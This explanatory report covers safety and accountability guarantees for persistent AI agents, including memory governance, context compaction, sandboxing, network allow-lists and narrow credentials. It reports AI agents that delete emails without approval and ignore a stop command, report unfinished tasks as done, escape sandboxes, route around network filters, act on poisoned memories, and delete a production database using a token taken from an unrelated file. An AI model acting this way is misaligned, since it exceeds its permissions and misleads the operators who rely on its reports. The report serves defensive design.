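# AI Agents with Persistent State: What an Operator Can and Cannot Guarantee about Safety and Accountability

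## Persistent agents, their operators, and what counts as a guarantee

A persistent agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, carries them out through other software, and keeps information from one session that affects what it does in later ones. That information may be a note about a customer, a password, a half-finished task or the time of its next scheduled run. The agent's operator is the person or firm that configures and runs it and can change or revoke its permissions. Operators want to promise customers and staff that their agents will behave, but some of these promises are much better supported than others.

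By autumn 2026, large companies were offering such agents to ordinary subscribers. OpenAI announced its Dots in September. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after its user closes the chat. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both Dots and Meta's rival product, Muse, can access emails, logins and calendar events.

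### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot send an email or open a file, and it has no access to last week's conversation unless that conversation is in its input. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out these actions and adds past conversations to the input.

Suppose a customer writes to a small kitchen-equipment firm to say that the kettle from order 5121 arrived broken. The harness combines standing instructions, stored notes, tool descriptions and the customer's message into an input for the model, and sends it to the provider, the company that supplies the model. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model outputs either a text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Here it might call the order-lookup tool with the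 value 5121. The harness intercepts the request, runs the lookup, adds the result (the observation) to the input, and calls the model again. The model might next call the refund tool and then reply to the customer, which ends the loop. The ordered sequence of actions and observations is called the trace.

Real harnesses add a lot of bookkeeping to this. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects a model of the operator's choice to messaging channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. Its *Agent loop* gives the order as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. Before OpenClaw runs a tool, it checks the call against the tool's schema, which declares the values the tool accepts. If a refund tool expects a number, this check would reject "some money" but allow $6,000, unless the schema set a lower maximum.

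In the loop, the model's output is only a request. Ordinary code turns the request into a side effect (a change outside the agent's own state, such as a sent email). This is useful to an operator because that code can also block the request. For instance, OpenClaw does not run a tool call that a model prints inside a text reply, even if the call is complete. The model has to issue the call again through the proper interface.

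### What persistence adds

Many agents forget everything when a task ends. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, a user spends forty minutes on Monday getting an agent to repair a line of code that fails on Windows. On Wednesday, a new session starts with an empty context and produces the same faulty line. Developers have built ways around this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also starts each session fresh, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how instruction files written by people and notes written by Claude carry over between sessions.

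*Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), turns this difference into a definition that one can check against a real system. An "always-on" agent, here called a persistent agent, has an identity that survives restarts, maintains durable state of its own that it can change, and uses that state in later actions. Writing to a store that the agent never reads does not meet the third condition. Running continuously is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a program that wakes once a day and consults its notes is persistent, but one that runs all day and resets between requests is not.

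An agent that resets picks its action *a* from the current input *x* alone, so *a* = π(*x*), where π is the agent's way of choosing. A persistent agent also uses its stored state *s*, so *a* = π(*x*, *s*), and each session may change *s*. For the resetting agent, according to Ding and colleagues, it is enough for safety that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. A persistent agent can meet both conditions and still act wrongly because of something that entered *s* in an earlier session.

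Persistent state includes much more than memory. Ding and colleagues also count task lists, permissions, credentials, schedules and audit records, and they want each side effect to remain traceable to the stored item that authorized it. A login that an agent keeps after its user meant it to lapse is therefore a problem of persistent state. For consequential state, they also call for "temporal accountability", which means that the system should record what information it had at each point and why it acted, and that there should be a way to find and repair state that later turns out to be contaminated. They think current systems often fail at this and that researchers have given it too little attention. In the 435 works they coded, the share that touched on forgetting, auditing or rolling back state has risen from 12% to 46% since 2023, while attention to storing and retrieving state was already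 near its current level at the start.

Ding and colleagues' argument applies to state that an agent both keeps and acts on with consequences. An agent that handles a firm's money and customers keeps plenty of such state. One can object that most stored state is disposable. If an agent has noted the wrong favourite colour, for example, someone overwrites it and no harm follows. Ding and colleagues accept this objection where the state is short-lived.

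### Persistent state in practice: OpenClaw's files

Much of OpenClaw's persistent state is in plain text files that anyone can open and read, though the scheduler keeps its records in a database. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the layout of the files.

| Where | What it holds | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
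| `SOUL.md` | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| `USER.md` | The user's preferences, phrased as commands | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| `MEMORY.md` | Long-term facts and decisions | Private sessions with the user |
| `memory/`, one file per day | Daily log | Recent days at the start, older ones on demand |
| Automation jobs | A schedule, a prompt and private notes for each job | When the job runs |

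Configuration and credentials sit in a separate directory on the same machine.

The agent can edit its own instructions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the starting text for a new workspace, contains the line "Learned a lesson: update `AGENTS.md` or the relevant skill" (a skill is a stored procedure for a kind of task). *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues of six OpenClaw agents run in a laboratory in February 2026, also describes an agent that can modify its operating instructions through conversation. Edits take effect without any further step. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* notes that there is no compilation or deployment, "just markdown files that shape behavior" (markdown is a simple text format).

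These files only shape behaviour. The OpenClaw developers state that the tools section of `AGENTS.md` does not control which tools are available. If an operator deletes the sentence "you may issue refunds", the model's input changes, but the refund tool still works. To disable the tool, the operator has to change the configuration or the credential behind it.

The agent also acts without anyone messaging it. At the time of the February experiment, OpenClaw prompted each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist file. Current versions no longer read that file. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates an ordinary scheduled job, "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default and has its own notes that the agent can rewrite during a run. Other jobs run at set times, such as a summary at seven each morning. According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, a built-in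 scheduler stores the jobs and starts the agent. A model cannot start itself, so jobs run on schedule only while the Gateway, the harness's central process that contains the scheduler, is running.

### The office agent and the people around it

From here on, the example is the firm with the broken kettle, an invented company with twelve employees and one persistent agent. The agent reads and answers the office mailbox, edits the customer database and issues refunds of up to $200 per order. It keeps a memory file and wakes every 30 minutes to check for new mail. Employees can also message it directly.

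Four parties can influence this agent, and they differ in what each can change. The provider can change the model, through training and through limits built into its service. The operator, here the firm's owner, can change the instruction files, the tool permissions, the credentials and the choice of model. Users, here the employees, give the agent tasks and can change its memory by asking it to remember something. Third parties, such as customers and anyone else who knows the email address, can change only the text that the agent reads. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction between the owner, the provider and "non-owners", who interact with the agent without administrative authority. They also warn against confusing a displayed identity with a verified one.

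The harness does not enforce all of these boundaries. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use them. It supports use by a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and advises against sharing an agent among people who do not. An office mailbox is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because strangers write to it. Since the agent can edit its memory and its instructions, a sentence from a customer's email could end up in a file that the owner regards as theirs alone.

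The developers of the harness can also change how an agent behaves, although they never touch the firm's settings. When OpenClaw moved its half-hourly check to ordinary jobs, the migration removed the special suppression of duplicate alerts. An operator who had only installed the update could start receiving the same alert twice.

### Four strengths of claim

When the owner says "the agent will not do that", the claim may be based on a proof, a statistical bound, measures that make the behavior less likely by an unknown amount, or only hope.

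Suppose every refund call passes through a short function that forwards the call only if the amount is $200 or less. A programmer can prove that this function never forwards a larger amount, whatever input it receives. This is a formal guarantee, meaning a statement that holds in every case covered by listed assumptions. Here the assumptions are that the payment service accepts refunds by no other route, that all amounts are in dollars, and that the machine runs the code the programmer examined, unaltered. None of these assumptions concerns the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model makes a mistake or a fraudster has manipulated it.

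The owner needs test data to set a statistical bound. Suppose the owner tests the agent on 1,000 emails, drawn at random from the kind it will handle, and it files every one under the right customer. If errors are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The owner can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the agent misfiles fewer than 3 emails in 1,000. At forty emails a day, that could still mean a mistake roughly every eight days. The bound also assumes that future emails resemble the test emails and that the agent stays the same. The second assumption is hard to justify for an agent that rewrites its own notes.

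Often nobody can say how frequently a safeguard will fail. OpenClaw's default instructions include a rule to confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not ask for. A model with this rule in its input probably asks more often than a model without it, but nobody can work out from the wording how often it will fail to ask, especially when somebody is trying to make it fail. The OpenClaw developers claim only that such guardrails reduce the risk of abuse. They advise assuming that the model can be manipulated and limiting the damage that manipulation can do.

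If an agent reports "refund issued, record updated" and the owner does not check, the owner is only hoping that the report is true. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. Looking at the payment account takes little effort and would give the owner better grounds for believing that the refund was issued.

Engineers use the term "engineering assurance" for evidence from design, testing and operation that makes a statement credible without proving it. Most of what an operator can honestly offer is of this kind, and it is not always less useful than a proof. The proof about the refund function is sound, but it has no bearing on whether the customer's kettle was really broken. The owner could learn more about that from a well-run test of how the agent handles complaints.

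### Why a guarantee names its trusted base

The trusted base of a guarantee is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A guarantee that does not specify its trusted base is incomplete, just as it is incomplete to say that a safe is locked without saying who has the key.

The refund limit shows how quickly the trusted base can grow. The firm's limit is $200 per order, but a function that checks each call separately would forward a $150 refund today and another $150 tomorrow for the same order. To enforce the limit, the function needs a running total for each order, and that stored total becomes part of the trusted base. If the agent can edit the file that holds the total, the guarantee depends on the agent leaving the file alone, and the proof no longer covers a model that a fraudster has manipulated.

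OpenClaw's defaults raise the same problem on a larger scale. The workspace is only the directory where the agent starts, and the OpenClaw developers warn that the agent's tools can reach the rest of the machine unless the operator turns on sandboxing. In the default setup for a single trusted operator, commands on the host also run without an approval prompt. The developers treat any person who can modify the harness's configuration as a trusted operator, but on default settings the model may be able to modify that configuration with a single shell command. Any guarantee that relies on the configuration to limit the model would then also rely on the model itself, which is what an operator would least like to have to trust. In its account of running persistent agents in-house, OpenAI lists trusted control-plane services (the software that configures and supervises the agents) alongside sandboxing,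 agent identity and monitoring.

### Five promises

The owner of the kitchen-equipment firm would like to make these promises about the office agent:

1. It never refunds more than $200 on one order unless a person approves.
2. It never reveals one customer's data to another customer or to anyone else outside the firm.
3. Nothing that an outsider writes to the mailbox becomes a standing instruction to the agent.
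4. The owner can stop it at any time and undo whatever it did wrong.
5. For every refund, email and database change, the firm can show afterwards what happened and why, and can name a person who answers for it.

The three promises present different problems. The refund promise is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up at some finite point in the trace. Here, that point is the refund that takes an order past $200 without approval, and software can watch for it. The promise about standing instructions is harder even to state, because some requests from outsiders should outlast the session. A customer who writes "please use my work address from now on" is making such a request, and the firm would look foolish if its agent ignored it. The owner also cannot undo everything that goes wrong, because the agent sends emails and the owner cannot remove them from a customer's inbox.

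## How stored state changes later behaviour

In March the sales manager of the kitchen-equipment firm tells the office agent that Harbour Café, a trade customer, may buy the stand mixer for $340 instead of the usual $420 until the end of June. The manager also tells the agent to check with her or him before offering that price on more than five mixers. The agent saves a note and uses it correctly all spring, but in July the note leads it to make an offer that nobody at the firm has approved.

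Ding and colleagues describe the life of a stored item as a loop. The agent observes something, writes it down, validates it, organizes it, retrieves it and acts on it. Later the agent may update or forget the item, audit how it used the item, or roll back the item's effects. An error can enter at any stage and often shows up only several stages later.

### The life of one note

In March, the harness puts the manager's message into the model's input, and the model chooses what to keep and writes "Harbour Café: stand mixer $340". The note is true, but it omits the end date, the limit of five and the name of the person who set the price. Anyone who has only this note in July cannot recover those details. According to Ding and colleagues, most work on memory systems treats writing as compression and does not address who authorized an item or for how long.

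Ding and colleagues propose quarantining new items until the harness has checked that their authority is current and their source trustworthy. Of the 435 works in their survey, 87 touch on this stage, most only by filtering what the agent retrieves. The office agent has no quarantine, so a note takes effect as soon as the agent saves it, whether it came from the manager or from a customer's email.

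A few weeks later, the agent condenses its daily logs into its long-term memory file and shortens the note to "Harbour Café gets trade prices", which now covers everything in the catalogue.

In July the café asks for a quote on eight mixers. A search of the agent's memory finds the $340 note because the words match. Researchers have studied retrieval more than any other stage (269 of the 435 works). But the benchmarks that Ding and colleagues reviewed usually score only whether a search returns the right content, so an expired price would pass.

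The agent then quotes $340 each for eight mixers, $640 below the list price. The manager's permission has lapsed, and the quantity needs approval in any case. But the email tool works, the agent is allowed to answer customers, and the café's request is honest, so a check of the July session alone would find nothing wrong.

The manager notices and tells the agent that the mixer now costs $450 for everyone. The agent adds the new price to its memory, but the old price is still in the March log, and the next search may return either one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which, once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only appended new facts to memory did worse than agents with no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

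Finally, suppose the café closes its account and asks the firm to erase its data. An employee deletes the line in the memory file. Copies survive in the daily logs, in the search index and perhaps in a procedure for quoting to cafés that the agent worked out from this case. Some memory systems only lower the weight of old items instead of deleting them, so the items come up less often but the right query will still find them.

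### The fields of a governed record

Ding and colleagues propose that a system store each item as a record with eight fields, *s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩. For the café's price, a complete record might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the café's price |
|---|---|---|
| Value, *v* | The content | Stand mixer at $340 |
| Authority, *a* | Who or what allows the item to influence actions | The sales manager |
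| Scope, *c* | The users, tools, groups and period it applies to | Quotes to Harbour Café until 30 June, up to five mixers |
| Mutability, *m* | Whether it can change, and how | Only a newer price from the manager replaces it |
| Provenance, *p* | Its sources and how the system transformed them | Message of 4 March, shortened by the agent |
| Recovery handle, *r* | Links to the decisions and side effects it influenced | Quotes of 12 April and 3 July |
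| Type, *k* | Evidence, preference, policy, skill or executable commitment | Policy |
| Time, *τ* | Its place in the order of changes | Entry 212 |

Most memory systems explicitly represent only the value of a stored item. The item's type matters because it determines how strict the other fields need to be. Wrong evidence may mislead the agent, but a wrong skill is a procedure that the agent will carry out.

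These fields help only if the right component fills them in. If the model fills in the authority field itself, a fraudster can manipulate it into writing "the sales manager" there. Shah and Kathrotia have ordinary harness code produce such records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness can identify which channel a message came through, so it can fill in the source without relying on the model.

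### Five invariants and how the office agent breaks them

An invariant is a condition that every step of a process should preserve. Ding and colleagues name five for stored state.

Under authority monotonicity, a record may influence an action only while a current, unrevoked authority covers it. Authority may shrink over time but must not silently grow back. The July quote breaks this rule because the manager's permission ended in June. The agent would also break it if it kept using a login that the firm gave it for the Christmas rush and meant to withdraw in January.

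Scope non-expansion means that no step may silently widen the people, tasks or period a record applies to. The agent broke this rule when it condensed its logs and replaced a price for one product with a reference to trade prices in general.

A summary can shorten the content and still preserve provenance if it keeps enough information about the origin for someone to verify, attribute and revise the item later. If the agent merges the manager's messages and the café's emails into one paragraph on pricing, nobody reading that paragraph six months later can tell what the firm agreed to and what the café only asked for.

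Deletion propagation means that deleting a record also removes it from summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and anything else the system derived from it. The employee who deleted one line from the memory file did not achieve this. Deletion propagation also conflicts with keeping permanent records, because nobody can erase the café from a log that nobody can alter. Ding and colleagues regard this conflict as unresolved.

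Rollback traceability requires a link from each action to the records that justified it, so that whoever finds a bad record can list the actions to repair. Without such links, the manager would have to read all mail sent since March to find every quote based on the old price. Only 27 of the 435 works offer any form of rollback.

These five invariants limit how errors spread, but they do not make the stored content correct. If the manager had typed $34 by mistake, the agent could satisfy all five and still sell mixers at a tenth of the intended price.

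### Why one safe session does not vouch for the next

An agent that resets after every task trivially satisfies all five invariants, because they concern records that outlive a session and it keeps none. Ding and colleagues call such an agent safe in a narrow sense but useless for long-running work. It can still do damage within a session, and any emails it sent to customers remain in their inboxes after the reset.

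A persistent agent picks its action π(*x*, *s*) from the input *x* and the stored state *s*, so a good result in one session shows how it behaves for only one value of *s*. The session then changes the state to *s*′. If the same email arrives again next week, the agent's action will be π(*x*, *s*′), which nobody has observed yet.

To conclude from a safe result that later sessions will also be safe, the owner would need to know that the agent acts safely from its present state and that every session that starts in a safe state also ends in one. Sessions without problems give evidence of the first condition but much less of the second, because a bad note can stay in memory without effect until a matching request arrives. In the café's case, every quote from March to June was correct, although the note had lacked its end date from the first day.

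### When a stranger's claim becomes a fact

The firm wants to promise that nothing an outsider writes to the mailbox becomes a standing instruction. Suppose a customer mentions in an email that they are on the firm's trade price list. If the agent stores "customer is on the trade price list", the note looks the same as one the sales manager might have dictated. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authority collapse", in which the system keeps the claim but loses the fact that its source had no power to authorize anything. This can happen even if the claim is true and contains no hidden command.

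To measure how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. The histories in each pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later request, but in one the user states the claim directly, while in the other it comes only from a source that cannot authorize its use, such as an outside report or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers ran the histories through 49 combinations of seven memory-writing methods and seven models. In 48 of them, at least some stored memories carried more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorized claims.

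On average, the systems kept an unauthorized claim in 26% of cases and gave it too much authority in 17.8%, about two thirds of the claims they kept. The average rate of giving a claim too much authority was 5.2% with GPT-5.5 and 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers also gave seven models such a memory, stripped of its source, and the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a complete pipeline, which had to store and retrieve the claim by itself, the rate was 16.9%. It fell to zero when the system labelled each memory to show whether the user had authorized it. Success on legitimate tasks hardly changed, going from 39.7% to 40.0%.

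A rate of zero in a test is strong evidence for labels, but not a formal guarantee. A model chose which message supported each memory, and ordinary code derived the label from the sender's role. If the model chooses the wrong message, the label will be wrong too. The pipeline also failed at more than half of the legitimate tasks, so a more capable one would have more chances to act on a bad memory. In the office, the harness can usually distinguish an employee's message from a customer's email. A customer's email forwarded by an employee is harder to label, because the employee sent it but the customer wrote it.

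Someone can also plant a claim on purpose, and the harm can come after their last contact with the agent. A fraudster might write only once, in May, and the agent might act on the stored note in August. Filtering the August mail would not help, because nothing in it looks suspicious. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved instructions from it, and later recalled them on other websites.

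### Instructions lost when a conversation is compressed

An agent can also lose an instruction within a single session. A model accepts only a limited amount of input, so when a conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Developers call this compaction.

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails without permission (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". It started deleting emails and continued after Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW". According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reportedly had to terminate the agent from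 the Mac mini that hosted it. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost.

This is Yue's own explanation, offered with some doubt. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that they had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions they could find and may have missed one. Such a leftover instruction could also have contributed.

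In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction alone could produce such an accident. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards.

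The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of those sessions ended in deletions. Deletions also occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. Losing the instruction therefore accounts for most of the deletions, but keeping it did not always prevent them. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds and five wordings of the follow-up message, so they are not 100 independent trials and the exact rates are uncertain.

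In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues planted 15 constraints of this kind in long conversations, one at a time. The compaction methods they tried kept 17% on average, but results varied widely. One commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Marking a constraint as important helped somewhat. Compacting earlier helped more, and in one setting about 90% of constraints were kept when the conversation was a tenth as long. Many of the test conversations were separate exchanges joined together, which may have made the constraints easier to lose. But the researchers also looked at 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

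The proposed remedy uses a small second model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a list of constraints. The harness attaches this list to every summary. This method preserved more than 90% of the constraints, and the main model then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of two-option questions.

Yue's agent ended up with something similar. According to TechBriefly, it wrote a rule into its memory that forbids bulk operations on email without explicit approval. OpenClaw loads the long-term memory file in private sessions with the user, so a rule stored there would not depend on a summary of one conversation. The model may still fail to follow the rule, as happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. The office agent's limit of five mixers has the same weakness as long as it exists only as text.

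### Errors that enter early, and slow drift

Lost instructions and mislabelled claims can both put a false belief into an agent's state. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such beliefs afterwards. They open with a run in a simulated software company, where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

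The study covered 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, drawn from two public collections. An annotator read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, this fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The median distance from the fault to the visible failure was another 67% of the run.

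In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something the agents had observed or been told contradicted the error before the failure. They acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. For example, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the false belief. Typically, the agents made a new plan based on the same mistake. Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs.

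The annotator was a language model, Claude, following a written protocol. Wang, Wen and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators using the same protocol, but they did compare their results with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. The results and the labels agreed within one step in 59% of the 88 runs. This is only a partial check, because the human labels measure something slightly different.

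The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out any run that succeeded because the agents noticed contrary evidence and corrected themselves. The figures therefore do not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. The runs were benchmark tasks in sandboxes, mostly question answering, and none changed a system that outsiders use. Most were short, since 59 of the 95 came from a system whose runs had a median of 9 steps. They do not show how often a live office agent fails. They do support the claim that an early false belief can survive to the end of a run even when the agents have evidence against it. A persistent agent can also carry such a belief into its next session.

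Drift is slower, shifting the agent's behaviour over weeks although no single step looks like a mistake. For example, an owner might approve twenty refunds above the limit in a row, all for broken kettles. The agent notes that the owner always approves these. A later summary shortens this to "kettle refunds: approved", and the agent stops asking, treating a series of single approvals as a standing permission.

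Ding and colleagues cite work on how routine interactions gradually weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation and widen what it will do unasked. Wang, Wen and colleagues classified 36 of their 95 runs as showing drift. They also cite a 2025 simulation of a vending business in which every model had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. All of this evidence comes from simulations and benchmarks, and it does not establish how often an agent in daily use will drift.

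### Is most state disposable?

A sceptic can accept all these failures and still doubt that a small firm needs eight fields for every note. Ding and colleagues concede that short-lived state can simply be overwritten, without keeping such records. They also consider the objection that many agents serve one trusted user, in which case fine-grained permissions might add work without reducing risk.

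Ding and colleagues reply that consequential state is common, and that designers must still justify leaving it ungoverned. Agents in production hold credentials, permissions and lists of open tasks, and errors in these persist across sessions. Failures also occur in the small, trusted settings that the objection is about, such as Yue's inbox, which involved one user, one agent and no attacker. Ding and colleagues also point to systems built to learn from experience that, over long periods, did worse than the same systems without memory.

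The last point equally supports an easier remedy, which is to store less. If every note expired after 90 days unless someone renewed it, the café's price would have disappeared in early June. That is a few weeks too soon, but the agent would only have had to ask the manager. The expiry would also have to apply to the summary, or "Harbour Café gets trade prices" would remain there after the original note had expired.

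The owner can treat much of the agent's memory as disposable. The agent can safely lose the tracking number of a delivered kettle, but not the running total of refunds on an order. Some notes are hard to sort in advance, because a trivial detail such as a customer's favourite colour becomes important if the agent later uses it to fill in an order for forty mixers.

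## Isolation and credentials: limits outside the model

The office agent's limit of five mixers exists only as text. The owner can set a firmer limit by withholding the means to act. An agent cannot delete a file its machine cannot access, or log in with a password it cannot obtain. Such a limit holds whatever the model outputs, but it depends on the software that enforces it and on the owner having closed every other route to the same result.

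### A separate machine for the agent

Programs open files and send data through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container gives a program its own view of files and other programs, but shares the kernel of the host, the computer it runs on. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers the weaker barrier because a hostile program in a container can attack the host's kernel directly. In a microVM (a stripped-down virtual machine), it would first have to break out of the monitor, the program on the host that runs the virtual machine.

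A container's trusted base includes the host's whole kernel, while a microVM relies mainly on the monitor and the processor. Both also rely on the operator's settings. If the owner shares a folder with the agent's machine, isolation does not protect that folder.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each agent job in its own microVM and treats everything inside it as hostile. The microVM has no network card and connects only to a program on the host, through a few channels. The trusted base is still large. The system has about 25,600 lines of code and also relies on the monitor, the host's operating system and everyone with full rights on the host. It passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but feeding malformed data to its components exposed nine problems, which Ghosh says are now fixed.

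Isolation assumes that the trusted base has no flaw that the agent can exploit. Operators should not take this for granted with the strongest models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model, with its safeguards off, broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network in all 12 runs. Prasakis also cites an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

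Many people do not isolate their agents. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional and university networks, so the figure is only a rough indication. The obstacles they named included difficult installation and awkward file sharing between the sandbox and the host.

### Network allow-lists

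The office agent has to reach its model and the mail service, so it cannot work on a completely sealed machine. The usual compromise is an allow-list of network addresses that the agent may contact. In Tracekit Box, the program on the host enforces this list. If the agent tries to contact any other address, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The trusted base consists of this program, the list and the services on it.

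An allow-list can fail if some traffic bypasses the filter. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by a route the network filter did not cover.

Even a filter without gaps controls only which services the agent can contact. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box does not check what the agent sends to an allowed address, and that some allowed services can pass data on to others. The office agent's mail service must be on the allowed list, and it will deliver a customer's address and order history to any recipient.

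### The confinement problem

Computer scientists knew of this difficulty long before language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a person who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its author. Wrong results are themselves evidence that the program failed, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson listed ways a program can leak data and sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels, such as the program's bill for its services, exist for a good reason but can have extra information encoded in them. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can slow the computer down and speed it up in a pattern that another program observes. This may be slow,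 but with suitable coding it works reliably as long as the effect on the computer is not zero.

Lampson's first condition for confinement is that the program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. If it is, forbidding it to call any other program is enough to confine it, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical". A weaker rule lets it call programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. To block the legitimate and covert channels, the caller must determine everything the program puts into them, and the operating system must enforce this. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit how much information each channel can carry.

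A persistent agent violates the first condition by definition. The office agent can read about one customer's debts on Monday, save a note, and mention them to another customer on Thursday, in a message that would look like ordinary email to a network filter. Keeping a separate memory for each customer would prevent this leak, but the agent could then no longer use one customer's report of a faulty batch of kettles when the next customer complains.

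The owner could limit how much information the agent can send through email replies, which are a legitimate channel. For example, the agent could be restricted to choosing among 16 fixed replies, with ordinary code filling in the customer's own details. Each choice would then carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is too little for a street address, although a patient attacker could collect more over many messages. The firm would also lose most of the reason for using a language model to answer its mail.

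### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its task requires. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that an agent's access to tools be narrow, temporary, auditable and revocable. The trusted base is the service that accepts the credential, because it has to check the credential's scope and expiry date on every request.

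Tracekit Box also keeps the real credentials out of the agent's machine. The agent sees only a placeholder, which the program on the host replaces with the real key in requests to the key's service. A manipulated agent therefore cannot send the real key to a fraudster, but it can still misuse the key through the host while the job runs.

Narrowing an agent's permissions cannot prevent misuse of the ones it keeps. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization in language-model agents, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email, which can summarize meeting notes or extract password-reset links. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) list the "confused deputy" among the threats to agents. This is an agent that uses a legitimate permission for the wrong person or purpose, as the office agent would if it looked up a customer's order at a stranger's request.

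An operator can also overestimate how much a restriction achieves. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file, and examines which of them three coding agents could bring about in different settings. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the shell, which can run any command. The agent could reach the same 537 outcomes with or without the restriction. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes fell from 552 to 76. These figures count the outcomes each setting permits. They don't measure how often an agent would cause them, and they weight trivial and disastrous outcomes equally. For the office agent, they suggest that disabling a "delete customer" tool achieves little if the agent also has a shell and the database password.

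### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in this way on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

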